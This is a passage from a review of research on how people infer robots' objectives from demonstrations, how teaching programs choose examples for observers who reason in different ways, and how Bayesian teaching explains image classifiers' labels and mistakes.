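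The hybrid's correlations with people's ratings ranged from .40 to .61, presumably depending on which approximate model supplied the objective-based half. At its best, it accounted for about 37 percent of the variation in the ratings, more than twice as much as either kind of reasoning alone. Huang takes this as a sign that people use both kinds.

That conclusion needs an independent test. Huang built the hybrid after seeing that people did badly on strategies they hadn't been shown, then evaluated it on the same data. The environment classes and strategies also came from hand-written rules. Huang suggests that a program could find them by clustering environments and trajectories, but the reported correlations use the hand-made ones, which already contain much of what a person would need to notice. Huang also does not appear to have refitted the tolerance or sharpness of the five approximate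 models to people's ratings, as Baker and colleagues did with their models. Refitting might have narrowed the hybrid's lead.

The hybrid formula in the thesis compares a probability with a raw total of similarities. That total can grow with the number of examples, so the result depends on how it is scaled. The table above rescales both columns to 100 percent. If the new environment belongs to a class the observer has never seen, every trajectory gets a total of zero and the hybrid makes no prediction. People can still answer in that case, and in the driving study they answered better than when they had seen only the opposite strategy. A usable hybrid would have to fall back on the inferred objective when the observer remembers no relevant examples.

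Taking the smaller prediction is also only one way to combine the two. In the delivery example, an observer who averaged them would give the muddy route 45 percent, compared with 25 percent under the hybrid. Grids like this one, where copying and inference give different predictions, are the most useful for finding out what people do. *Neural computations underlying inverse reinforcement learning in the human brain* applies the same idea to learning from another agent's choices among slot machines. Copying the agent works well when its preferences match the observer's, but when they are opposed, it leads her to the machines she likes least. Working out what each machine pays leads her to the right one even then.

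### Habits and programs

All the objective-based models assume that an observer sees the robot as planning, but people may sometimes see it as following a habit or routine. In *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind*, Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2016) point out that much human action comes from habit, so an observer who always looked for a plan would often be mistaken. They ran studies on whether and when people take habits into account in understanding others.

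*Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) represents such routines as short computer programs. It gives the example of someone stepping into a crosswalk, whose actions an observer can predict from the usual routine at crosswalks without knowing where the person is going. The paper's system, ROTE, shows a language model part of an agent's trajectory and asks it to write many short Python programs that could have produced it. ROTE then weights the programs by Bayes' rule. Each program predicts one action at every step. If the agent takes that action, the program gets a likelihood of $1-\epsilon$. Otherwise, it gets $\epsilon$ divided by the number of actions it did not predict. A wrong prediction therefore lowers a program's weight without ruling it out, as with a candidate objective under the soft likelihood.

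To test ROTE on human behavior, the researchers had ten people act out ten routines on a grid with colored blocks, such as patrolling the edge or carrying blocks to a corner. Another 25 people watched the start of these recordings and predicted the next five actions. ROTE predicted the actions about as accurately as these observers did, and more accurately than a system that inferred goals and beliefs by inverse planning. When predicting ten actions ahead, ROTE still got only about a third of them right, compared with a sixth for guessing among the six possible actions.

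This result shows that programs are a good way for a machine to predict people. It is much weaker evidence that people think of one another as programs. The study compared ROTE's accuracy with people's, but didn't test whether ROTE could predict the observers' answers, including their mistakes. ROTE also did better than people on some repetitive routines, such as moving up if possible and otherwise down, while people did better on patrolling clockwise and on routines with a goal, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner. If people were doing what ROTE does, they should find the same routines easy. People's advantage on routines with a goal fits inverse planning better, although it may partly reflect the small language models that ROTE used, which had at most 16 billion parameters. People had also seen three extra trajectories from each agent before predicting. Jha and colleagues say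 that researchers still need to test whether the programs match how people reason.

Bigelow and Ullman (2025), in *People Evaluate Agents Based on the Algorithms That Drive Their Behavior*, tested people's attitudes to programs more directly. They taught participants a simple block-based programming language, then showed them pairs of maze-solving agents and the programs that controlled them. Across three tasks with 598 people in total, participants preferred agents that reached the goal in fewer steps, had shorter programs, or had programs that would solve more mazes. In the pairs that tested the last two preferences, the agents did equally well in the maze on the screen. Participants could read the programs, so the study doesn't show whether people infer programs when they see only behavior.

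The delivery robot could provide that test. Someone who has seen it take a two-step detour and refuse a four-step one might adopt the rule "go around mud if the detour takes two steps or fewer". On grids with one patch, this rule agrees with a mud cost of 3. But if there are two patches in the way and the detour takes four steps, the rule implies that the robot will go through the mud, while a cost of 3 implies that it will go around. An exemplar-based observer who treats the two examples as the same situation, "mud in the way", would have seen each strategy once and would be undecided. Nobody appears to have fitted all three kinds of model to individual people's answers on grids chosen to separate them.

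## Choosing examples when the observer's way of inferring is unknown

A teaching program usually has to choose examples before it has any evidence of how the person watching will reason. That person may infer an objective, compare new situations with remembered ones, or do something else. The evidence so far suggests that people differ and that the mix of styles depends on the task, so researchers probably can't build a single way of reasoning into every program.

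### Copying in one task, inferring in another

Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019) chose examples for two kinds of learner in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*. The inferring learner works out an objective with a soft likelihood and then plans. The copying learner has no notion of reward and uses exemplar-based reasoning, expecting an agent to do what it did in similar situations. For the inferring learner, they used a version of SCOT, the algorithm that covers a policy's half-spaces. For the copying learner, they repeatedly added the situation that left the fewest wrong predictions elsewhere.

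They tested both sets of examples on 147 people, in two tasks. In the medical task, an agent treated simulated HIV patients, deciding from six blood measurements whether to give each of two drugs. They disguised the names of the disease, drugs and measurements so that participants couldn't use medical knowledge. In the grid task, an agent moved over tiles of five colors, each with its own reward. Each participant saw one set of examples for one task, predicted the agent's action in nine new situations, and then described how they had decided. One researcher classified the descriptions and another checked them.

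| | Medical task | Grid task |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who described copying similar cases | 78% | 15% |
| Participants who described inferring rewards | one person | 27% |
| Accuracy with examples for the copying learner | 45% | 38% |
| Accuracy with examples for the inferring learner | 33% | 37% |
| Accuracy from guessing | 25% | 20% |

In the medical task, most people copied, and people predicted significantly better from the examples chosen for copying. Copying makes sense here because inverse planning requires knowing what each action leads to, and these participants didn't know how the drugs affected the blood measurements.

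The benefit of matching may be smaller than it looks. The copying set showed 12 separate situations, while the inferring set showed four sequences of three consecutive situations, which were probably more alike. The copying set's greater variety might have helped people whatever their style. The researchers also picked test situations in which the choice of examples should matter. For a simulated copying learner, the matched examples raised accuracy by 34 percentage points on the nine test situations, but by only 13 points over all the situations that the examples left out.

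In the grid task, matching made no difference overall, but accuracy varied widely between people. Participants who described inferring rewards got 66 percent right, while those who described copying got 27 percent. More than half of the descriptions were too vague to classify, and the overall average implies that the people who gave them also got about 27 percent right. Most participants therefore learned little from either set of examples, which left little room for a difference. The choice of examples also made no difference among those who described inferring rewards, but there were only 20 of them.

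Reward-based reasoning was more common in Narayan's study of the delivery and skateboard tasks, where 15 of 25 people relied mainly on it. Of the other ten, two mainly copied, four mainly restated the task, three mainly said how confident or confused they were, and one fitted no category. Restating the task and stating confidence or confusion aren't ways of inferring anything, so we can't tell from the study how those seven people reasoned. Two coders sorted people's explanations of their answers into these categories, and they agreed on 78 percent of the 72 explanations that both read. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was .63 (0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

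People who reasoned about rewards tended to predict the robots better than the others, both immediately and on a second test 24 to 36 hours later. But there were 15 of them and only one to four people in each of the other groups, and the one person outside the categories sometimes did better still. The direction of causation is also unclear, because people may have written about rewards only once they had worked out the penalty for mud, and the rest may have had only the instructions to repeat. Narayan also suggests that people who naturally reason about rewards may be better at this kind of prediction.

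### Observers who think they are being taught

Two people who infer objectives in the same way may still disagree because only one of them assumes that a teacher chose the examples. Ho and colleagues model a teacher who prefers demonstrations that leave the observer with a strong belief in the truth. The delivery robot doesn't perform for its audience, so its teacher can only choose the grid. Applied to grids, their rule becomes

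$$P(E \mid w) \propto P(w \mid \xi^*_E)^{\alpha},$$

where $P(w \mid \xi^*_E)$ is the belief that an ordinary observer would have in the true weights $w$ after seeing the robot's best route on grid $E$. The larger $\alpha$ is, the more consistently the teacher picks the most helpful grid.

Suppose the teacher can show only one grid, with either a two-step or a four-step detour around a mud patch. If the penalty for mud is 5, the four-step grid is more helpful, because a robot that takes that detour rules out penalties of 1 and 3. If the penalty is 3, the two grids are equally helpful. An exact learner who sees the robot take the two-step detour, and assumes nobody chose the example, considers 3 and 5 equally likely. If she knows a teacher chose it, she can reason that the teacher would probably have shown the four-step grid if the penalty were 5. With $\alpha = 1$, her belief in 3 rises to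 60 percent. If the teacher always picks the most helpful grid, one example makes her certain of 3.

This inference goes wrong if the program chose the grid for some other reason. Many lessons start with an easy example regardless of the robot's objective. If mud costs 5 and the lesson opens with the two-step detour, she will lean toward 3 because of a choice that carried no information about the objective.

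An assumption of helpful teaching could also explain some of the driving study's results. People who had seen the car merge only behind other vehicles expected it always to merge behind. This was a reasonable conclusion if they thought someone had picked the examples to give them a fair picture of the car, because a helpful teacher would have shown the car merging ahead if it ever did so. The study didn't test this explanation.

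The experiments by Ho and colleagues support the model of the teacher more than the model of the observer. In one experiment, 59 people moved to one of three goals on a grid. Those who had to show a partner which goal held the reward took a route that distinguished it from the others on an average of 1.8 out of 3 trials, compared with 1.1 for those who only had to reach it. Ho and colleagues left the question of whether observers can use a teacher's intentions to future research. A designer can reduce the uncertainty by telling people how the program picked the examples, although people may not take this into account.

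### One set of examples for everyone

The simplest way to deal with unknown styles is to look for examples that work tolerably well for all of them. If $\psi$ stands for a style of inference, a cautious program could choose the environments that maximize

$$\min_{\psi}\; P(w^* \mid \xi^*_{E_1}, \dots, \xi^*_{E_n}, \psi),$$

the belief in the true weights of whichever learner ends up least convinced.

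In the delivery world, the doubled pair of grids, with two mud patches and detours of four and eight steps, is a good choice by this standard. It convinces both the soft learner and the learner with a tolerance much more than the original pair does, and the exact learner is certain with either pair. A designer who didn't know which learner was watching could therefore use the doubled pair.

Huang made a similar comparison for driving. The program chose a sequence of examples for each observer model. Every simulated learner then watched every sequence and was scored by its final belief in the true objective. Each learner did best with the sequence chosen for it, as the design guarantees. When the program assumed the wrong learner, the sequences chosen for physical distance worked best. One of these, the sequence chosen for a tolerance on physical distance, also did slightly better than the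 others with learners who missed a feature.

Physical distance probably works better because two cars in clearly different places have usually also made different trade-offs, and often used different strategies. An example that looks clearly different from what other objectives would produce can therefore convince several kinds of learner. A difference in reward may be less useful to someone who judges by eye, because it can come from brief hard braking that hardly changes the car's position.

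The cross-table gives beliefs as shades of gray, not numbers, so it doesn't show how large the advantage was. Each sequence was also the best for one particular learner. Huang didn't search for a sequence that did well across all the learners, and there may be a better one.

In Huang's simulations, learners who were twice as cautious as the program assumed stayed near zero whatever they watched. If a program had to include these learners and no other environments could teach them, every set of examples would score almost the same under the minimum rule, so the rule couldn't choose between sets. The program could instead compare each learner's belief with the best that learner could have reached, and choose the set with the smallest maximum shortfall. Learners whom no examples can teach would then not affect the choice.

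Huang's simulated learners all inferred an objective. Finding one set of examples that also suits people who copy is harder. In Lage and colleagues' grid task, the examples chosen for the inferring learner let it predict all nine test situations, but the copying learner got only one right from them. The examples chosen for the copying learner let it predict seven, but the inferring learner got only two right. People's accuracy was just under 40 percent with either set, which is better than either learner did with the other's examples.

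Lage and colleagues didn't test a mixture of the two sets. A program that adds an example of every strategy, as in the driving study, produces roughly such a mixture. Someone who copies then has a case of each kind to remember, and someone who infers only has to watch a few extra examples. But the driving study's evidence that adding these examples helps people was fragile.

### Averaging over styles

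A program that protects its worst learner may give up a lot for the sake of a few unusual people. If the designer has some idea of how common each style is, the program can maximize the average belief instead. Losey and O'Malley (2019), in *Enabling Robots to Infer How End-Users Teach and Learn Through Human-Robot Interaction*, write the prediction as

$$\hat b^{\,t+1}(\theta) = \sum_{\psi} b^0(\psi)\, \frac{b^t(\theta)\, \pi(a \mid \theta, \psi)}{Z(\psi)}.$$

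Here $\theta$ is what the robot wants to convey, such as its goal or its weights, and $b^t(\theta)$ is the person's current belief. The likelihood $\pi(a \mid \theta, \psi)$ is how probable someone with style $\psi$ thinks the robot's action $a$ would be if $\theta$ were true, and $Z(\psi)$ rescales that person's beliefs to sum to one. The robot averages the resulting beliefs across styles, weighting each by $b^0(\psi)$, its estimate of how common that style is. It then picks the action that gives the highest average belief in the true $\theta$.

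In one example, a robot arm reaches for a plate while a person tries to tell whether its goal is the plate or a cup. The arm can move directly toward the plate, exaggerate slightly by swinging away from the cup, or exaggerate fully. It can make the same three kinds of motion toward the cup. Some people learn best from exaggeration. If the plate is the goal, they expect the direct, slightly exaggerated and fully exaggerated motions toward it with probabilities of 0.10, 0.30 and 0.45. Others learn best from direct motion and expect the same three motions with probabilities of 0.35, 0.20 and 0.15.

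These figures leave 0.15 and 0.30 for motions toward the cup. Suppose each kind of person divides the remainder evenly among the three cup motions, giving each 0.05 or 0.10, and that the same figures apply in reverse when the cup is the goal. If someone who learns from exaggeration starts out undecided and sees a direct motion toward the plate, their belief that the plate is the goal becomes $0.10/(0.10+0.05)$, or 67 percent. The table gives the belief for each motion, and the average if both styles are equally common.

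| Motion toward the plate | Learns from exaggeration | Learns from direct motion | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 67% | 78% | 72% |
| Slightly exaggerated | 86% | 67% | 76% |
| Fully exaggerated | 90% | 60% | 75% |

Slight exaggeration has the best average, although it isn't the best motion for either kind of person. It beats full exaggeration by only about one point. Under the same assumptions, it has the best average only when people who learn from exaggeration make up between 37 and 61 percent of the audience. Below that range the robot should move directly, and above it the robot should exaggerate fully. This fits one of Losey and O'Malley's simulations, in which 80 percent of the users learned from exaggeration and the averaging robot chose exaggerated motions.

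Maximizing the minimum produces a tie between direct and slightly exaggerated motion, because both leave the less convinced person at 67 percent.

The arm in this example changes its behavior for the audience, but the same calculation applies if the robot always behaves optimally and the program only chooses environments. The styles could then be the observer models from earlier sections, each assigned a share of the audience. Nobody knows those shares for any real audience, and Lage and colleagues' results on two tasks suggest that we would have to estimate them separately for each kind of task.

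### Inferring the style from a person's answers

If the robot knew each person's style, it could exaggerate fully for some people and move directly for others. The average belief would then be 84 percent instead of 76. To get closer to this, Losey and O'Malley have the robot revise its estimate of a person's style as the lesson goes on:

$$b^t(\psi) \propto b^{t-1}(\psi)\; P\big(u^t \mid \hat b^{\,t}_{\psi}\big).$$

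Here $u^t$ is the belief that the person shows after the robot's latest action, and $\hat b^{\,t}_{\psi}$ is the belief that she would have if her style were $\psi$. The closer the two are, the more probable $\psi$ becomes. Losey and O'Malley compare them using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The robot then uses the updated probabilities, in place of $b^0(\psi)$, when it chooses its next action.

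They tested the method on 100,000 simulated users. The robot that inferred each user's style taught the goal faster than robots that assumed one style for everyone. It was also faster than the robot that only averaged, which kept compromising even when it could have learned about the user. After about five interactions, the robot that inferred styles taught as well as one that knew each user's style from the start. This held even when its initial estimate was wrong, for example when it assumed the styles were equally common but 70 percent of users learned best from direct motion.

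The problem was much easier in these simulations than it would be with people. Every simulated user followed Bayes' rule and had one of the two styles on the robot's list. The robot could also read each user's exact belief after every motion. Losey and O'Malley call this the simplest case and suggest that a real robot might instead give the person a test or watch them do the task.

Ordinary answers carry far less information than exact beliefs. After a slightly exaggerated motion toward the plate, a person who learns from exaggeration believes with 86 percent probability that the plate is the goal, while the other kind of person believes it with 67 percent. A robot that knew this probability exactly would have a good idea of which kind of person was watching. Suppose instead that it can only ask "Plate or cup?", and that people give each answer as often as they believe it. If the person says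 "plate", the probability that she learns from exaggeration rises only from 50 to 56 percent. The robot would typically need 25 to 30 such answers, each about a new pair of objects, to be about 95 percent sure of her style, and she would probably have learned what she needed to know long before then.

The robot can speed this up by choosing actions to which the two kinds of people respond differently. Losey and O'Malley add a term that rewards learning about the style:

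$$a^t = \arg\max_a \left\{ b^{t+1}(\theta^*) - \lambda\, H\big(b^{t+1}(\psi)\big) \right\}.$$

The first part is the person's predicted belief in the truth, $\theta^*$. The entropy $H$ measures how uncertain the robot will still be about her style. It is 1 bit when two styles are equally likely and 0 when the robot is sure. The parameter $\lambda$ sets how much of the person's belief in $\theta^*$ the robot will give up now to learn about her.

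In the plate example, full exaggeration separates the two kinds of people best, because it leaves one kind with 90 percent belief and the other with 60 percent. Averaged over the person's possible answers to "Plate or cup?", the robot's remaining entropy about which kind of person it faces is 0.91 bits after full exaggeration and 0.96 after slight exaggeration. The robot exaggerates fully if $\lambda$ is above about 0.22, because this difference then outweighs the one percentage point of belief that full exaggeration loses. Even then, it needs about a dozen answers to be 95 percent sure which kind of person it faces.

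The choice of question can help more than the choice of motion. In the delivery world, an observer who has seen only a two-step detour can be asked what the robot will do when the detour around a mud patch takes six steps. If she infers an objective with a sharpness of 1, she will say "through the mud" with 85 percent probability. If she copies remembered examples, assume as before that this probability is 5 percent. A program that considered the two styles equally likely could then be 94 percent sure that she infers if she says "through the mud", and 86 percent sure that she copies if she says "around it". The program learns more about her style from one question of this kind than from ten answers about the plate and the cup.

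But the robot has to use the same answers to learn both what the person believes and how she came to believe it. A wrong answer could mean that she reasons as the robot assumed but missed an example, or that she reasons differently. Lee and colleagues' particle filter avoids this problem by tracking her beliefs and keeping her way of inferring fixed. Losey and O'Malley also assume that a person's way of inferring stays the same throughout. They note that if it changes, the robot could gradually discount old evidence, but the robot would then need still more answers.

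A person may also have a style or a hypothesis that isn't on the list. In Lage and colleagues' grid task, one participant thought the agent was trying to reach the center of the screen, although the instructions said it went only by tile color. *Can you see how I learn?* reports that an observer thought an agent crossing a frozen lake wanted to reach the exit "as safely as possible", but its reward didn't include safety. A program will assign such a person to the nearest style on its list, and may end up giving that wrong style a very high probability.

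### Letting people ask for examples

People can also choose examples themselves, which doesn't require the program to know how they reason. Qian and Unhelkar (2022), in *Evaluating the Role of Interactivity on Improving Transparency in Autonomous Agents*, let people set up a situation and see what the robot would do in it. They compared three ways of teaching. In the direct condition, a program chose all the examples using Huang and colleagues' method. In the custom condition, people requested all the examples. In the hybrid condition, people decided how many examples to request and how many to let a program choose.

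The hybrid condition used a new teaching program, which plans a whole sequence of examples instead of picking the best one each time. It also has a different aim. Huang and colleagues' program maximizes belief in the true weights, but this one maximizes the share of situations in which the person should predict the robot's action correctly. If $b(e)$ is the person's belief in hypothesis $e$, and $K_e$ is the share of situations in which that hypothesis gives the right action, the program maximizes

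$$\sum_e b(e)\, K_e.$$

This gives credit for hypotheses that have the wrong weights but nearly always predict the right behavior. It still assumes that people update their beliefs by Bayes' rule over 24 to 32 candidate objectives.

Twenty-four people, aged 18 to 31, learned about three simulated robots, each with a different way of teaching. One robot did rescue jobs in a fixed order of priority, one drove to the nearest odd-numbered door, and one picked items off a conveyor belt for recycling. Participants could see each robot's action in 25 situations. They then answered 20 multiple-choice questions about what that robot would do and ranked its possible objectives.

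Participants did well overall, answering 75 percent of the multiple-choice questions correctly. Average scores were higher in the hybrid condition than in the direct condition for every robot, with the largest reported difference for the recycling robot (90 percent compared with 68). But the overall effect of the teaching method was not significant, either for predicting actions (p = .17) or for ranking objectives (p = .22), and only eight people learned about each robot with each method. The method did affect how people rated the experience (p = .049), and three quarters of them wanted to have both kinds of example and decide the balance themselves.

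The conditions also differed in more than who chose the examples. The hybrid and direct conditions used different teaching programs, so the new program may account for some of the difference. Both programs presented examples as runs of five consecutive steps, while people could use each request on a different situation.

People who requested all their own examples did about as well as those in the hybrid condition. Qian and Unhelkar suggest that people may know what they are missing better than the program's model can predict. One participant wrote that requesting examples let them test a hypothesis about the robot's priorities. Someone who tests one hypothesis at a time, as in the win-stay, lose-sample theory, can ask for the example that would refute it, but a program can choose that example only if it has inferred the hypothesis.

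Asking takes some skill, however. *ASQ-IT* (2023) describes a tool for querying an agent's behavior, and its first user study tested whether people with no AI background could formulate queries. The researchers introduced 40 people to a simulated highway and to the idea of an AI agent, quizzed them after each explanation, and then let them explore the agent with the tool. Qian and Unhelkar's participants had an easier task because they only had to arrange a scene and ask what the robot would do. A passenger asking about a self-driving car would have to specify lanes, speeds and distances, and might not know which of them matter.

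Observers who request their own examples can't ask about what they don't know they are missing, a problem that examples chosen by a program avoid. Rich and Gureckis found that people can fall into learning traps partly because they decide for themselves what to try. An observer who has never noticed the recharging points won't ask for a grid that tests their value. Someone who is sure that mud costs 5 has no reason to ask about the four-step detour, the one example that would correct her. Qian and Unhelkar kept the program's examples in the hybrid condition because of this problem.

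## Using the same method to explain machine learning models

People also need to predict the behavior of machines other than robots. For example, someone who oversees an image classifier, a program that assigns a label such as "barn" to a picture, needs to anticipate its mistakes. Patrick Shafto's research group at Rutgers University has applied machine teaching to this problem with a method called Bayesian teaching.

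### The teaching equation

Yang, Folke and Shafto (2021), in *Abstraction, Validation, and Generalization for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, write the method as

$$P_T(x \mid \Theta) = \frac{P_L(\Theta \mid x)\,P(x)}{\sum_{x'} P_L(\Theta \mid x')\,P(x')}.$$

The target $\Theta$ is the conclusion that the person should reach, and $x$ is a set of examples. The learner model $P_L(\Theta \mid x)$ gives the modeled learner's belief in the target after seeing those examples. $P(x)$ expresses any prior preference among sets, such as a preference for small ones. Together, these determine the teacher model $P_T(x \mid \Theta)$, which gives the probability of choosing that set for the target. If there is no prior preference, this probability is proportional to the modeled learner's belief in the target after seeing the set.

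If the target in the delivery world is a mud penalty of 3, a soft learner with a sharpness of 1 ends up 51 percent sure of it after the original pair of examples and 77 percent sure after the doubled pair. A Bayesian teacher with only these two options would show the doubled pair 60 percent of the time (77 / (77 + 51)), while Huang and colleagues' program would always show it. Yang and colleagues argue that always choosing the highest-rated examples is fragile because it can produce consistently poor explanations if the learner model is wrong, whereas choosing by probability can do better on average. Choosing by probability also shows people some examples that the model rates lower, so researchers can check the model's predictions.

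Folke, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images*, credit the formula to an account of pedagogy that Shafto, Noah Goodman and Thomas Griffiths published in 2014. In that account, the teacher picks examples with the learner in mind and the learner expects this, as do the observers who think they are being taught. The image experiments use only the teacher's side, so their learner models make no inference about why someone chose the examples.

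### A classifier's label as the target

A robot's objective may have five weights, but a modern image classifier has millions, few of which would mean anything to a person. The learner therefore usually has to infer the label that the classifier gives to one particular picture. The examples are pictures from the classifier's training data, and the learner has to generalize from them but doesn't have to plan.

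The person's prior beliefs also differ. Someone observing the delivery robot has no strong opinion about how large the robot's penalty for mud is, but someone looking at a photograph of a barn already knows what it shows. If the classifier labels the photograph "flagpole", the examples have to lead her to expect a label she knows is wrong.

In the robot studies, people saw some examples and then predicted the robot's behavior in new environments. Here, the program needs the classifier's label for each picture to choose new examples for it, so it could simply show people the label. Success therefore shows that the examples helped people identify the label, but not that people could predict the label of a picture without such help.

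### Barn or flagpole?

*Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (Yang, Vong and colleagues, 2021) reports the main experiment. The researchers recruited 656 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and kept the 631 who spent at least a second per question. Participants guessed which of two labels a "robot" would give to each of 150 photographs. The robot was a version of ResNet-50, a widely used neural network, trained on the ImageNet collection of labeled photographs. It labeled 50 of the photographs correctly and the other 100 incorrectly. The researchers told participants that the robot sometimes made mistakes, but never told them whether their guesses were right.

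The experiment had 15 conditions. People saw either real category names or "Category A" and "Category B". They saw helpful examples, random examples or no examples. Some also saw a map of important regions, shown either in color or by blurring the rest of the picture, while others saw no map. The researchers left out the three combinations with neither real names nor examples, since people could only have guessed.

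Each set of examples contained two pictures from each category. To find a set, the program drew 1,000 random pairs from each category, which gave it a million combinations. It scored them with a learner model that also used ResNet-50 to extract features from the pictures. For a photograph $d$ that the classifier labels $y^*$, the learner's belief in that label is

$$f_L = \frac{f(d \mid \tau^{*})}{f(d \mid \tau^{*}) + f(d \mid \tau)},$$

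where $\tau^{*}$ is the pair from the classifier's chosen category, $\tau$ is the pair from the other category, and $f$ is how probable the photograph is as another member of a pair's category. If the photograph is four times as probable given the flagpoles as given the barns, the learner is 80 percent sure that the classifier will say "flagpole".

Helpful sets scored above 0.8. The "random" sets had scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, so about half of them should have led the learner to the wrong answer. Comparing helpful sets with random ones therefore partly means comparing good examples with misleading ones.

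To make a map, the program hid random parts of a picture in 1,000 ways. It then averaged these masks, giving more weight to those that left the classifier confident in the label. The regions that stand out support the label. In the barn photograph, the map emphasized the weathervane more than the building, which hinted at "flagpole". An existing technique called RISE uses the same calculation. The calculation fits the teaching equation if the mask is the example, but the "learner" is then the classifier itself.

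### Belief projection

Yang and colleagues expected people to assume by default that the classifier would see what they themselves saw, an assumption called belief projection. A person who recognized every picture and always projected would predict all of the classifier's correct labels and none of its mistakes. The table gives the percentage of people's predictions that were correct when the categories had their real names.

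| Pictures | No explanation (76 people) | Helpful examples and maps (66 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier right | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Classifier wrong | 32.5% | 44.0% |
| All | 49.8% | 55.0% |

The explanations reduced projection only slightly. On pictures that the classifier got wrong, people still expected it to be right 56 percent of the time, down from 67 percent. They also became worse at predicting the classifier's label when it was right.

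The overall gain in accuracy depends on how often the classifier is wrong, which was two thirds of the time in this experiment. If the explanations had the same effects for a classifier that was right 90 percent of the time, people's overall accuracy would fall from 80 to 75 percent. The explanations would raise accuracy only if the classifier were wrong on more than about 36 percent of pictures. A designer might still use them below that level if missing a mistake did much more harm than doubting a correct label.

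Across all conditions, maps raised the odds of predicting a mistake by about half and lowered the odds of predicting a correct label by about 40 percent. Having examples rather than none made no significant difference to either. Compared with random examples, helpful ones more than doubled the odds of predicting a correct label, but the difference for mistakes was small and not significant (p = .08). So the examples chosen with the learner model mostly confirmed what people already thought, and the maps did most to reduce projection.

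Seven raters had judged how familiar each pair of categories was. When a pair was more familiar, people predicted the classifier's correct labels more often and its mistakes less often. The maps weakened both tendencies. Examples were most useful for unfamiliar categories that the classifier got right. For instance, someone who can't tell a Yorkshire terrier from a silky terrier can learn the difference from pictures of each.

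In a separate study, 74 people chose which of two pairs of examples had influenced the classifier more. They picked the helpful pair over a random pair 53 percent of the time, and over an unhelpful pair (one with a score below 0.2) 64 percent of the time.

The statistical models in the main experiment allowed for differences between people but not between photographs. The tiny p-values for many of these effects, which are based on tens of thousands of answers about 150 photographs, therefore overstate how certain we can be about other photographs.

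### Projection or trust?

These results don't show that people project their own beliefs. People might instead expect a classifier to be accurate, and so choose the true label whenever they know it. The familiarity results fit this explanation equally well, because people know the true label more often for familiar categories.

Questions without a right answer could separate the two explanations. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) reports an experiment in which people predicted a generative AI system's choices. They projected their own choices onto it about as much as they did onto other people. This supports belief projection, although the study also found a separate bias toward expecting AI to behave like humans in general.

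But people also expect AI to differ from them. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), participants overestimated AI agents' performance relative to their own. They also expected an agent that was good at one thing to be good at others, even after seeing evidence to the contrary. Someone who thinks this way would expect the classifier to be right about pictures that she found difficult.

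### Adversarial images and chest X-rays

Folke and colleagues tested the method on natural adversarial images, which are ordinary photographs that a classifier confidently mislabels. Each of 160 people judged 89 pictures with maps, examples, both or neither. All the examples had a score above 0.8. The table shows the chance that a typical participant predicts the classifier's label, calculated from the coefficients of the study's statistical model.

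| Pictures | Neither | Examples | Maps | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, classifier wrong | 26% | 35% | 49% | 47% |
| Ordinary, classifier wrong | 27% | 32% | 44% | 39% |
| Ordinary, classifier right | 97% | 88% | 95% | 88% |

Maps again helped people anticipate mistakes more than examples did, and adding examples to maps made predictions slightly worse. The text says maps helped about four times as much as examples on adversarial images, but the coefficients imply a little over twice as much. Unlike in the first experiment, examples helped people anticipate mistakes, but they also lowered accuracy on correct labels by nine points. No group saw examples chosen another way, so we can't tell whether the learner model contributed to either effect.

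*Explainable AI for medical imaging* (Folke, Yang and colleagues, 2021) applied the method to a network that checks chest X-rays for a collapsed lung (pneumothorax). The participants were seven radiology residents and a medical student. For each X-ray, the program chose four examples: a correct positive, a correct negative, a false alarm and a missed case. Participants then saw a map of the X-ray and predicted the network's diagnosis. On average, they predicted correctly for six out of eight X-rays.

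The result is hard to interpret because nobody made predictions without explanations. The map also showed the network's probability of pneumothorax for each pixel. The network's diagnosis depends on how many pixels have a high probability, so participants could have worked out much of the answer from the map. In another part of the study, they decided whether to certify the network for images like the one shown. They certified it more often when it was right, but adding examples to the map made no reliable difference.

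### Does the modeled learner reason like a person?

In the 2021 image experiment, the learner model and the classifier used the same network. Yang and colleagues justify this by pointing out that ResNet-50 learned from human labels and reproduces them well. People who saw no explanations also did better on categories that the network classified accurately. This suggests that people and the network find similar categories hard, but it doesn't show that they draw the same conclusions from four pictures.

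Sharing the network causes a problem when the classifier is wrong, because the learner model extracts the same features from a picture as the classifier does, including the ones that led to the mistake. The learner model therefore already contains what people most need to learn about the classifier. Given four pictures, it can predict that a barn will get the label "flagpole" even when a person sees no resemblance.

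The results fit this worry. Yang and colleagues propose testing a learner model on its full range of predictions, including explanations predicted to mislead people. The 2021 data allow this test because the sets of examples had scores ranging from 0 to 1. People predicted the classifier's label more often for higher-scoring sets when the classifier was right, but the score did not significantly predict their answers when it was wrong (p = .89). The group later described the model's predictions as only weakly correlated with people's answers.

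### Replacing the network with a psychological model

That description comes from Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, which models how people interpret maps. A person who sees a map compares it with the map she would have drawn herself to justify each label. If $s_c$ is the similarity between the shown map and the one she would draw for label $c$, her belief is

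$$P(c \mid \text{map}) \propto P(c)\, e^{-\lambda(1 - s_c)}.$$

$P(c)$ is what she expects without a map, and belief projection enters the model through this term. The parameter $\lambda$ resembles sharpness, but applies to differences between maps instead of differences in reward.

Suppose a picture shows a toaster, and she initially assigns a probability of 70 percent to "toaster" and 30 percent to "quill". The map has a similarity of 0.8 to the map she would draw for a quill and 0.3 to the one she would draw for a toaster. With $\lambda = 4$, seeing the map multiplies the odds of "quill" by about 7, which raises her belief in "quill" to 76 percent.

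The researchers measured each part of the model on different people. A group of 41 predicted the classifier's labels for 89 pictures without maps, which supplied the initial expectations. This group expected the classifier to be right on 73 percent of pictures. Two more groups, of 65 and 72 people, marked the regions they thought mattered for each label. Then 46 people made predictions with maps. Across pictures, the share of people who predicted the classifier's label had a correlation of .86 with the share the model predicted.

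The correlation partly reflects the measured expectations, which already separate pictures that the classifier got right from those it got wrong. In a stricter, preregistered test, the model predicted people's answers better than those expectations alone did (p = .006). It also captured cases in which a map misled people. This is much better evidence about people than the 2021 study had for its network. But the researchers didn't use the model to choose maps, so they didn't test whether it would improve teaching.

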